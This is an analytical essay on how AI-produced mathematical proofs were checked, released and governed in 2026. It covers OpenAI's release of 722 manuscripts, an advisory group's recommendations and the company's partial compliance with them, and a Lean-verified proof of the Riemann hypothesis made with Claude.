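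In an earlier and more basic mistake, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He later deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, explains that the model had found existing answers on the internet. Futurism's *Do the Math* compared this to copying someone else's homework, which is a little harsh, because finding a forgotten solution can save a mathematician months of work. But Weil had announced a literature search as a discovery, and a test of the proofs' correctness might not have caught that mistake.

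Search engines help reviewers check whether a result is new, but they work badly when two authors express the same idea in different notation. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda describes how hard this check can be even for the person who knows the problem best. Two AI systems solved a problem she had set, using a published technique that her own solution lacked. Neither system cited a source. She became suspicious only because the two answers looked so alike, and she then had to find the source herself. If she had seen only one answer, she might have credited the AI with a new idea. A panel member from a neighbouring field would be even more likely to make that mistake.

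### Judging whether the result matters

Experts can often judge the importance of a theorem long before they can confirm that its proof is correct. The day after the October release, thezvi (2026) collected early reactions. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that one claimed result, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. Nobody could have refereed the proof in that time, but he could tell from the statement alone how far the result went beyond previous work.

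Most of the manuscripts are much harder to place. Buzzard looked at thirty in number theory and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him, one of which had been verified in Lean. Another number theorist might have picked a different seven. Poor writing makes the sorting harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten in Chile, however, found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better than before. One of the papers that a busy expert would delete may well contain an important theorem.

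Reviewers also need to know who posed the problem. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed the questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. A solution to such a problem can be valuable, but calling the problem "open" means much less when possibly nobody has tried to solve it than when three generations of specialists have tried and failed.

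Mathematicians have also begun to reconsider what they should reward. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October 2026, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends placing less value on being first to prove something when AI tools can supply the argument with relatively little work. It also recommends that departments give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. If the profession follows this advice, the importance of a machine-made proof will depend more on what people learn from it, which a panel can't assess in the week before a press release.

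### Counting the attempts

Senén Barro complained in August that OpenAI had left out its failures. That omission matters a great deal for claims about the model, though it doesn't affect whether a particular proof is correct. OpenAI did give a total for its October release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model received roughly 4,000 problems and that the company published the results it judged significant enough, grouped into 372 families. If each family stood for one solved problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor, or lower, because some families contain only partial solutions.

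OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and Sutherland also wants to see the problems that the model failed to solve. A list of these would help people who use the model as well as those who doubt it, since a doctoral student choosing a topic would want to know what the model could not do. Even skilled mathematicians cannot reconstruct the list from the published proofs, so reviewers have to get it from the company's logs or choose the problems before the model sees them.

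### Referees, contests and tests set by outsiders

Journals normally leave review to a few anonymous specialists, which can fail even when everyone tries hard, as it did with the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof in 1998. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a panel of twelve referees for the Annals of Mathematics spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% sure. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to check the proof by computer, in January 2003 and completed it in August 2014.

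The referees deserve credit for admitting how far they had got. But their review took twelve experts four years, which is more than AGMAI could devote to any one result, and it took another decade or so of work to replace their 99% certainty with a formal proof.

Contests are much easier to judge than research claims, because the organisers know the answers and can apply one marking scheme to everybody. A company can still weaken the review if it chooses its own graders or announces its score before the organisers are ready. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the organisers asked AI companies to wait until 28 July to share their results. Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that an OpenAI researcher announced a gold-medal performance more than a week earlier. School competition problems also give no practice in searching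 for prior work or judging importance, both of which cause much trouble in research.

First Proof applied the idea of a contest to research mathematics. Its organisers included Nikhil Srivastava, who later joined AGMAI. On 5 February 2026 they released ten questions that the contributors had solved in their own research but not published, and the solutions followed eight days later. In the team's own tests, Gemini Deep Research and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved two of the ten. Outsiders chose the questions and fixed their number beforehand, so nobody could hide the failures.

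The rules banned mathematical help from humans, but the team could not supervise what happened inside the companies. OpenAI disclosed that it had run its model with limited human supervision and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful. Team members also found it hard to tell how much people had contributed to other entrants' solutions. The organisers could address this in future rounds by running the models themselves, although a company might refuse to hand over an unreleased one. Even then, the method would need problems whose answers somebody already knows, so it can measure a model's ability but cannot be used to check the model's proof of an open conjecture.

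### The Riemann hypothesis claim

Volunteers did check such a proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, and did most of the work within two days. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" ones, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes dispute, posted a four-page note announcing a proof that he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper, and admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

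On the first day, Hindustan Times expected reviewers to need weeks to confirm that the Lean theorem matched the famous problem and that the proof contained no extra assumptions. The reviewers were much faster, partly because Loeffler and Stoll had already done the hardest part of the translation. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), published the year before, they had given a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of their work for Mathlib. Alpöge's file used Mathlib's definition, which is a few lines long, so reviewers did not have to wonder whether he had adjusted it to suit his proof.

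Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. It also reports that the independent kernel nanoda accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Sutherland knew of at least three other successful checks. On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean jointly certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces their wording.

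The certificate was issued before all the tests had finished. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) noted that the official Comparator run was still going the next morning and Buzzard was waiting for it. He added that the "generalized" version of the claim covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, although mathematicians often use the name for a much broader statement.

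The doubts about the computation have since almost disappeared. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own Comparator run on this version finished the next day, confirming that the theorems match the intended statements, and that all six kernels accepted the proof.

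Claude also helped with the checking. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision. This apparent circularity does little to weaken the checks in this case. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's checker follows strict logical rules and has little in common with a statistical AI model. Nanoda and Lean's official kernel are older than con-leche, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the tests without using an Anthropic product.

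Nobody needed access to Anthropic's internal model to check the proof. When a company keeps its model secret, a complete Lean file removes the main disadvantage outsiders face in checking correctness, and much of the need for an eminent panel. The checkers needed very large computers and expertise in Lean, but few of them had to know much about the zeta function.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" in a post that ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes, but added that no human understands it yet. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen more specific claims but does not yet fully prove any of them. Until somebody can follow the argument, nobody can say with confidence which of its ideas are new or whose earlier work the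 others came from.

In early December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) that the rules predate AI. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, they require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean file may well have shown that the proof is correct, but it does not meet any of these conditions by itself.

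### What nine people could read

If AGMAI's nine members divided 722 manuscripts among themselves, each would have about 80. If a member needed 40 hours to follow one proof, search the literature and write a short report, all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or 16 person-years of 1,800 hours each. All nine members would have to stop teaching and research for nearly two years. The 40-hour figure is an assumption, and a difficult proof can take far longer, as the Kepler referees found.

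Formalization removes only part of this load. Even if manuscripts with Lean code needed no reading, about 400 others would remain, or almost nine person-years of work. Those with Lean code also need some reading, because someone still has to compare the statements and look for missing credit.

The group could read a random sample instead. Five manuscripts per member makes 45, which would take each member five full weeks. If 5% of all the manuscripts contained a serious error, a sample of that size would include none of the faulty manuscripts about one time in ten. If the members found no serious errors in the sample, they could say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 45 of the 722 manuscripts were faulty. This would be useful information about the batch, but it would help little with deciding whether to build on one particular theorem, because the members would not know which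 manuscripts were faulty.

Ranking the results would make better use of the members' time. Nine people with broad knowledge could read the statements of the 372 families and pick out the few dozen that would matter most if true. Among these, they could give priority to manuscripts without Lean code and to those on which other manuscripts depend, since a single sign error invalidated three papers in October. They could then find referees for the selected results. Eminent mathematicians know whom to ask about an obscure topic in their subject, and a request from them is more likely to get an answer than one from a company's press office. They could do this only for a selection, because one referee per family would mean recruiting 372 people, or about 41 for each member.

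The members could also publish a list of the manuscripts they or their referees had read, so that nobody would mistake their advice on the release for approval of its contents. International Business Times reported in October that AGMAI had been consulted on the release but had not endorsed the findings. Its nine unpaid members could not honestly have endorsed more than a small part of them.

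## Advice on release, and what OpenAI did with it

AGMAI published its advice on 29 September 2026, eight days after its launch. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and wrote that it had drawn on the advice. Both texts are public, so it is fairly easy to check which recommendations OpenAI followed. It is harder to tell whether it followed them because of AGMAI, since OpenAI's August release already had several of the features AGMAI later asked for.

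### How AGMAI reached its recommendations

AGMAI began with the feedback form on its website, which asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results but given no details. More than 600 people replied, according to *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which contains AGMAI's recommendations. OpenAI does not seem to have helped draft them. Hairer wrote in the first week that only the nine members took part in their conversations.

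Six hundred replies in about a week is a good response to a web form, but respondents chose whether to answer. Those who were angry with the companies or excited by the results had more reason to write than undecided colleagues. AGMAI claims the support of "a clear plurality of respondents", which need not be a majority. It could have used the same words if 45% had supported a recommendation, 30% had opposed it and 25% had written about something else.

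AGMAI also used the answers to make recommendations for any laboratory whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics, although the respondents had OpenAI's stock of finished proofs in mind. This hardly matters for the rules about citation, but it matters more for the advice on how quickly to publish. A respondent might want OpenAI to publish its existing proofs at once, so that colleagues can stop working on the same problems, without wanting every laboratory to hurry in future.

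### The principles, and papers that a human understands

The group started from three principles. Laboratories should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. If nobody understands a result yet, the laboratory must make sure that people come to understand it, and should help pay for that work. The mathematical community should lead the work, without direction from the laboratories.

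The first principle is a little surprising after the medallists' complaints about haste. AGMAI presumably wanted to shorten the time people spend unknowingly working on problems a machine has already solved. But it asked for both speed and careful write-ups without setting a timetable.

AGMAI recommends the traditional procedure when a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, whether or not a machine found the proof. The mathematician posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal for peer review and gives talks about it. At a talk, colleagues can ask why a step works, which tests the speaker's understanding in a way that a written proof does not. The procedure depends on an old rule that authors must understand their argument and have checked it themselves.

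### Five norms for papers that nobody understands yet

Many AI-written proofs have no such author, because the person who typed the prompt cannot follow the proof. AGMAI proposes five technical norms for these proofs.

In AGMAI's view, the laboratory should first improve the papers itself, instead of leaving this to mathematicians. It should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. This rule would have settled much of the August dispute over sphere packing, since nobody would have needed to know whether the model had copied Stephen Miller's argument or reinvented it. The laboratory should also have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction, precise theorems and no long-winded reasoning in invented terminology. AGMAI concedes that current models may not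 reach the standard it expects of people, but wants companies to do the best they can with them.

The results should then go promptly into a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls. Each paper needs a permanent identifier for citations and a record of later changes, because a mathematician who builds on a lemma has to know whether it has since changed. AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment on the papers, and it strongly recommends that laboratories stop using mathematical results to market their models.

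For each result, the laboratory should disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's chain of thought (the intermediate text it writes while working), the time taken and the estimated computing cost. Prompts matter because they can contain much of the mathematics. A prompt that names a promising method and three useful papers, for example, gives the model considerably more help than a bare request to prove a conjecture. AGMAI also encourages laboratories to publish the first, unedited outputs.

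Laboratories should formalize proofs as far as possible and follow Lean users' conventions, which include a challenge file for Comparator and a formalization.yaml file that describes the formal results. If formalization would delay the release too much, the laboratory may publish without it but should state clearly which parts a computer has checked.

The last norm is that the laboratory should document how AI came to be used on each problem. If it releases many results together, it should add a document explaining how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

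### Money and access

AGMAI also wants laboratories to fund the work of understanding their proofs, with more money for results that are more important or more complex. It wants non-profit institutions that already distribute research funding to choose the projects, without involvement from the laboratories or AGMAI itself. This would prevent a company from funding only flattering research, and AGMAI's nine members would not have to hand out a company's money to their colleagues.

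The recommendations end with comments on access to powerful models. The main argument, made in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, is that research on proprietary internal models could create a two-tier system, with laboratories moving ahead of everyone else and mathematicians becoming alienated from their own subject. Better papers would not solve this problem, because a university group may understand a machine-made proof perfectly and still be unable to compete to find the next one.

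### The release of 6 October

OpenAI stated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted AGMAI to develop best practices and had used AGMAI's advice and public recommendations to inform the release. It put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, with rules for revising and citing them. It added Lean code for many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used, and statistics on the problems attempted.

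The table compares this release with the recommendations. The last column shows what OpenAI did earlier, with the August results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and with the September Navier–Stokes proof.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October | Verdict | August results and Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | OpenAI called continued testing important | Not followed | Both came from internal models |
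| Release significant results as soon as possible | 15 days after OpenAI first reported more than 100 solutions | Followed | Navier–Stokes: two days after OpenAI had checked the proof |
| Preprint, journal and talks for papers that a human understands | No responsible mathematician named in the announcement | Unknown | August: OpenAI took responsibility for correctness as a company |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Better in some papers; further improvement promised | Partly followed | August: experts found serious omissions |
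| Write conventional, readable papers | Uneven; further improvement promised | Partly followed | August: people prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Use a repository that no laboratory controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository | Not followed | August: OpenAI's own GitHub repository |
| Provide permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Rules for revisions and citations | Partly followed | No such rules reported |
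| Do not use results as marketing | Computing measured in use of ChatGPT Pro, a paid product | Unknown | August: announcement also promoted free ChatGPT access for academics |
| Name the model | "Internal frontier model", the one behind Navier–Stokes | Partly followed | August: "an internal version of Astra" |
| Publish the prompts | Missing from OpenAI's description of the material | Apparently not followed | August: no; Navier–Stokes: offered privately to Buckmaster and Alpöge |
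| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Ten summaries for 372 families of results | Partly followed | August: a narration for all ten |
| Give time and cost for each result | Estimates of computing, with an average | Partly followed | August: $2,000 in total; Navier–Stokes: 88 hours, and $15 million at customer prices |
| Formalize as far as possible and state what is missing | Lean code for about 45% of manuscripts | Partly followed | Lean code for all ten and for Navier–Stokes |
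| Explain how AI came to be used on each problem | No such explanation in the announcement | Unknown | Navier–Stokes: OpenAI described the rumour that prompted it |
| Count comparable failures and explain the choice of problems | Statistics on the number of problems attempted | Partly followed | August: no count; Navier–Stokes: tried all open Millennium problems |
| Fund human understanding through independent non-profits | Funding promised; arranged through the Simons Foundation on 15 October | Followed, nine days later | No such funding reported |
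| Avoid a two-tier system of access | OpenAI said it was working to release the model | Not yet followed | August: free ChatGPT access for 100,000 researchers |

By this count, OpenAI followed two of the seventeen recommendations in full and eight in part, and did not follow four. Whether it followed the other three is unknown. The count is a poor way to grade the company overall because it gives naming a model the same weight as stopping research on it, but it does show that OpenAI responded in some way to most of the recommendations.

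### Who controls the repository

OpenAI wrote that it was still looking for a community-hosted repository that met the group's guidelines, and it may have had trouble finding one. Two weeks later, Harvard CMSA reports, the mathematicians at the Harvard summit recommended that their community build connected, curated repositories and accept new formats such as databases and interactive work. This suggests that the existing repositories did not suit a release like this very well. Waiting for a better repository would have kept the results secret for longer.

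OpenAI made the first withdrawals from its repository within a day, removing three faulty manuscripts, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) gives the new total as 719. OpenAI was right to withdraw them, but a repository's owner can also take down a paper because it is embarrassing, or change one without much explanation. Outsiders would prefer not to depend on the company's good behaviour.

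The number 719 also caused confusion in the press. Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, reported it as 719 previously unsolved problems. This is nearly twice the number of families, because several manuscripts often belong to the same piece of work. A short index listing the results separately from the files would have helped reporters as well as mathematicians.

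### Prompts, reasoning and computing

The prompts are the most important omission. AGMAI proposed that laboratories publish them, and OpenAI could have done so with almost no effort. OpenAI wrote that the details in its repository "include" the reasoning summaries, computing estimates and attempt statistics, so this list may be incomplete. But if OpenAI had published the prompts its advisers wanted, it would have had every reason to mention them. It has given no public reason for leaving them out. The prompts may reveal how OpenAI gets the best work out of its model, or some may contain mathematical hints that would make the results look less impressive.

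The reasoning summaries cover ten results, or fewer than 3% if each belongs to a different family, but they could help readers a good deal. According to the Greek publication Oikonomikos Tachydromos, Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complained in the Guardian that the ideas were buried in the AI proofs she had examined. In the same report, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney compares two results that Alpöge found with AI. He says mathematicians quickly understood the first, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, which showed them that they had been approaching the problem wrongly. The second, a month later, was enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how anyone had achieved it. A summary of the reasoning would be most useful for results of the second kind.

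OpenAI's figure for computing is easy to misread. The company wrote that the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports this as three hours per result, but the figure describes an amount of computing, not elapsed time. A hundred copies of a model working at the same time could use that amount in under two minutes. The figure is also hard to convert into a price because ChatGPT Pro is a subscription. The August estimate of $2,000 for ten results was clearer, but Willison (2026) took it to mean $2,000 for each problem, ten times OpenAI's figure.

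The average also seems to leave out the problems on which the model made no progress. If it spent three hours on each of about 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. This assumption is crude, since the model may have stopped quickly on some problems and run for days on others. But a university deciding whether it could afford similar research would need the figure that includes failures.

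### Why 372 families out of 4,000 problems is not a success rate

The partial solutions and the omitted minor results make the figure of about 9% unreliable. The figure also compares a number of families with a number of problems, and one family may contain solutions to several problems.

Even an exact count of solved problems would mean little unless readers knew how hard the problems were. If 1,000 of the 4,000 problems were fairly easy and 3,000 were hard, a model that solved 30% of the easy ones and 2.4% of the hard ones would solve 300 and 72, or 372 in all. A model that solved 9.3% of each would also solve 372, but 279 of those would be hard, so specialists would consider it far stronger.

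This is why AGMAI asked OpenAI to report failed attempts at problems "of comparable difficulty" and to explain how it chose its problems. ČT24, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI built test sets from unsolved problems in the most difficult areas of research, and that the October results came from this testing. The description leaves out how much effort specialists had already put into a typical problem.

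The number of attempts per problem matters too. If the model solved a problem once in fifty runs, the solution is just as valuable to mathematics as one it found every time, but a researcher who could afford only one run would probably fail. A table listing each problem's source, number of runs and outcome would answer most of these questions. OpenAI could produce one from its own records without having its mathematicians check more proofs.

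### What OpenAI was already doing

The Lean code in October is the clearest case of OpenAI doing what AGMAI advised, but not because of the advice. OpenAI had already published Lean proofs of all ten August results and of the Navier–Stokes theorem before AGMAI existed.

In the August files, noze found a formalization.yaml that listed twelve main results, each with the name of its Lean theorem, the file containing it and the axioms it used. The repository also had a directory of challenges for Comparator. AGMAI asked for the file and the directory about two months later. Both sides could have been following the community's existing standards, which AGMAI says include these files.

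In some respects OpenAI disclosed less in October than in August. All of the work came with Lean code in August but less than half did in October, and the reasoning narrations fell from one per result to ten for the whole batch. Preparing seven hundred manuscripts is much harder than preparing ten, which is a fair excuse for the missing formalizations, since those can take a long time. It is a weaker excuse for the missing narrations, because a model had written them in August and could probably have written a few hundred more with little effort. OpenAI also named the model, Astra, in August but did not name the model in October.

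The attempt statistics, the rules for revisions and citations, and the promise to fund workshops appear to have been new in October. Of these, the statistics are probably the most likely to reflect AGMAI's influence, because the group asked for them specifically and OpenAI had released no such count with its August batch. But before AGMAI asked, Willison had pointed out on 1 August that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed on, and he also wanted the prompts. Senén Barro had made the same complaint about failures. OpenAI may have been responding to them, to the medallists, or to its own mathematicians.

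The size of the release is another possible cause. A company that publishes more than 700 papers at once can expect corrections every week, so it would probably need rules for revisions even if nobody recommended them. OpenAI had also sought outside advice because it was unsure how to tell mathematicians about its results, so it would likely have changed its practice somewhat even if every mathematician it approached had refused to advise it.

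The one-week gap between the two documents also does not show how much the members influenced the release. A week leaves little time to rewrite hundreds of papers, so the public recommendations may have come too late to affect most of them. But the members had been in contact with OpenAI before then and may have given private advice that changed the release in ways outsiders cannot see. If so, they had more influence than the table suggests.

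An OpenAI release plan from before 21 September would be much better evidence of AGMAI's influence. If OpenAI had already planned to publish attempt statistics, AGMAI did not cause that change. If it had planned only a press call and a folder of files, the group probably had a large influence on the release. OpenAI could publish such a plan without revealing any mathematics. AGMAI could help by publishing a dated summary of its private advice, now that most of the results are public.

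### The Association for Human Mathematics' response

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a professional organisation based in the United States, accused OpenAI of ignoring the most important part of the advice. The Indian Express reports that AHM has 752 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing. Given that pledge, they were unlikely to welcome 722 such manuscripts, but their argument can be judged separately.

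AHM (2026) pointed out that AGMAI had opened its recommendations by asking companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. It argued that OpenAI had disregarded this central premise and with it the norms that make mathematics trustworthy. It added that mathematicians had not asked for the work, called the release of so many files at once "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The statement reached a wider audience when Terence Tao reposted it on his blog as a guest post.

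AHM describes the opening of the recommendations correctly. In its announcement, OpenAI thanked the group without acknowledging that it was rejecting one of the group's requests. Someone who read only the announcement could have concluded that the company had taken all the advice. ČT24 relays a similar observation from the New York Times, that OpenAI seemed to pay less attention to this key recommendation.

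The charge of "total disregard" goes too far, though. AGMAI wrote the rest of its recommendations for laboratories that continue such research, and OpenAI adopted at least part of many of them. AGMAI also wanted existing results released as soon as possible, and it explicitly provided for a laboratory that releases many at once. AHM may be right that mathematicians did not ask OpenAI to solve these problems, but AGMAI, which had consulted 600 people, did ask it to publish the solutions once it had them. AHM also wrote that OpenAI had claimed to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI, but the company had claimed only to have drawn on AGMAI's advice.

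Neither AHM's members nor AGMAI's respondents are a random sample of mathematicians. The two groups are similar in size, and some people may belong to both. The Harvard summit, whose participants included people from industry, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from AHM. Harvard CMSA recommends sustained partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, as long as mathematicians guide them and trainees benefit.

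### From October to December

AGMAI issued a statement on the evening of the release. According to ČT24, the group called the publication a beginning, not the completion, of the work of understanding the results and making them part of mathematical knowledge. Melanie Matchett Wood added by email that the members wanted to create standards that would make laboratories' results understandable to mathematicians. In these remarks, neither the group nor Wood told OpenAI which recommendations it had missed. François Charles, another member, later told AFP that he had legitimate concerns about how people enter the profession but was not at all pessimistic about the science. There is no sign that AGMAI had published an assessment of the release by early December, although its members know best what they had asked for in private.

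The most substantial change came on 15 October, when the Simons Foundation (2026), an American charity that funds research, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million, and the foundation will presumably supply the rest. According to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), the foundation will manage and award the funding, partly through an open call for proposals. The money will support workshops for researchers to examine recent AI-assisted results, learn to use the tools and develop shared standards.

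This is close to what AGMAI had recommended, because an existing non-profit institution chooses the projects. On 6 October OpenAI had said only that it would fund workshops and conferences, not who would distribute the money. The group's advice may have persuaded the company to give up control, but three organisations seldom agree on $15 million in nine days, so the talks had probably begun before the release. The foundation was an obvious partner anyway, because it had already supported Lean and held meetings on AI in mathematics.

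Not all of the $15 million is cash. Anthropic described its share as "funding, compute, and Claude access", and both companies will supply tools and computing to researchers the foundation supports. A mathematician who learns to use Claude at a workshop may become a customer, whether or not she helps to explain an AI-written proof. OpenAI's $5 million is only a third of what the company said a customer would have paid for an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes, and it comes to about $13,400 for each of the 372 families. AFP, in the report that Vanguard carries, called the programme a first sign of "pushback" from mathematicians, although two AI companies are helping to pay for it.

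Anthropic has also followed the recommendations selectively. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof in November, he supplied complete Lean code but no conventional paper, although AGMAI had asked for both. As far as public reports show, Google had announced no comparable funding or new release rules by early December. AGMAI had written its advice for Anthropic and Google as well, but only OpenAI had publicly said that it used it.

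## Who can slow or stop the research

OpenAI adopted many of AGMAI's suggestions about how to publish proofs, but it kept producing them with a model nobody else could use, and AGMAI's nine unpaid advisers could not prevent that. Other bodies have stronger formal powers. A committee at OpenAI can hold back a new model, and the trustees of a special trust elect some of Anthropic's directors. But these powers concern safety and the control of the company, and they give mathematicians no say in how fast a company works through their field's open problems.

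### From being told to appointing directors

OpenAI gave its internal model about 4,000 problems before the October release. Suppose a panel of mathematicians had wanted to withhold 300 of these problems because doctoral students were working on them. The table shows what the panel could have done with each of seven powers, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the panel could do | What the company could still do |
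|---|---|---|
| Being told | Prepare for the results, and warn colleagues if confidentiality allows | Start whenever it likes |
| Advising | Recommend leaving out the 300 problems | Ignore the recommendation |
| Publishing dissent | Tell the public that the company rejected the recommendation | Put up with the criticism and run all 4,000 |
| Receiving a reasoned reply | Make the company explain in writing why it needs the 300 | Give a poor reason and run all 4,000 |
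| Delaying | Hold up the 300 for 90 days | Run them on day 91 |
| Vetoing | Forbid the 300, or the whole run | Pick other problems, or refuse to renew the panel's contract |
| Appointing directors | Elect a board that opposes the run | Try to persuade the new board |

The order is approximate. A 90-day delay helps a student who needs two more months to finish a thesis as much as a veto would, but it does almost nothing for a first-year doctoral student. Electing directors is the strongest power because directors can dismiss the chief executive, but it is a clumsy way to protect 300 problems. Directors also owe their duties to the company, so they may act against the wishes of the people who elected them.

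Every power in the table depends on the first, because a panel cannot veto a run it has not heard about. A panel that meets once a month would have missed all of OpenAI's 88-hour effort on Navier–Stokes.

### AGMAI's request to stop

AGMAI has the three weakest powers, and they are incomplete. OpenAI has not promised to tell the members about new experiments. According to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the company also says the group will not be responsible for advising it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics.

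This wording does not forbid such advice, and the members soon gave some. AGMAI opened its recommendations by refusing to endorse testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and then wrote "we ask them to stop". It went on to advise companies that carried on anyway, which was realistic but made the request easier to ignore.

The request would slow mathematics less than it first appears. AGMAI objected to models that remain inaccessible to other scientists, so a company could meet the request by releasing its model before using it. Thousands of mathematicians could then try the model on any problem they liked, and open problems would probably be solved faster than before. That would help a university group that wants to compete with OpenAI, but not a student whose topic is solved in the first week. AGMAI also left "advanced" undefined, and a company could argue for a long time about which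 problems the word covers.

OpenAI did not stop, and four weeks after the request it announced three more results, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes. One extended the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around, to any number of dimensions. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. OpenAI dated its first Yang–Mills proof to 9 September, before AGMAI existed, so the request came too late to prevent at least that proof.

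### Altman's answer to mathematicians

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the complaints with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in a 29 October interview for Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). Altman said that on balance the world "deserves to understand how the universe works", and that he had "empathy for the method", presumably meaning the objections to how OpenAI had gone about it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*, The Verge reported that Altman had not directly acknowledged his company's effect on mathematicians before.

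TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* quotes Altman as saying that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". He admitted that the company's pursuit of mathematical challenges had sometimes got out of control. When Collison asked whether OpenAI had more unpublished breakthroughs, Altman replied, "We do. Of course."

Altman's principle is a good reason to publish a proof once it exists, and AGMAI agrees with him about that. It doesn't settle whether a company should search for proofs with a model that only its own staff can use. His unpublished breakthroughs are also hard to reconcile with the principle, although a few weeks of checking would justify the delay for some of them.

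He could have made a better argument from the value of the discoveries, since a pause would also delay everyone who could build on them. Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen sympathizes with both sides. He told reporters that every week or two AI results "annihilate" research projects that many people are still working on, but he called the result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis fantastic and compared it to floodlights coming on in a dark room. Nobody had independently verified that result when TechRadar reported his remarks.

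In The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, Altman also recalls that his colleagues watched the model solve the hardest research problems of their academic careers, one after another. A contract that gives a board a veto could easily cover a planned run on 4,000 problems, but it would be much harder to police an employee who tries his old thesis problem on the model one evening.

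### The physicists who held back a proof

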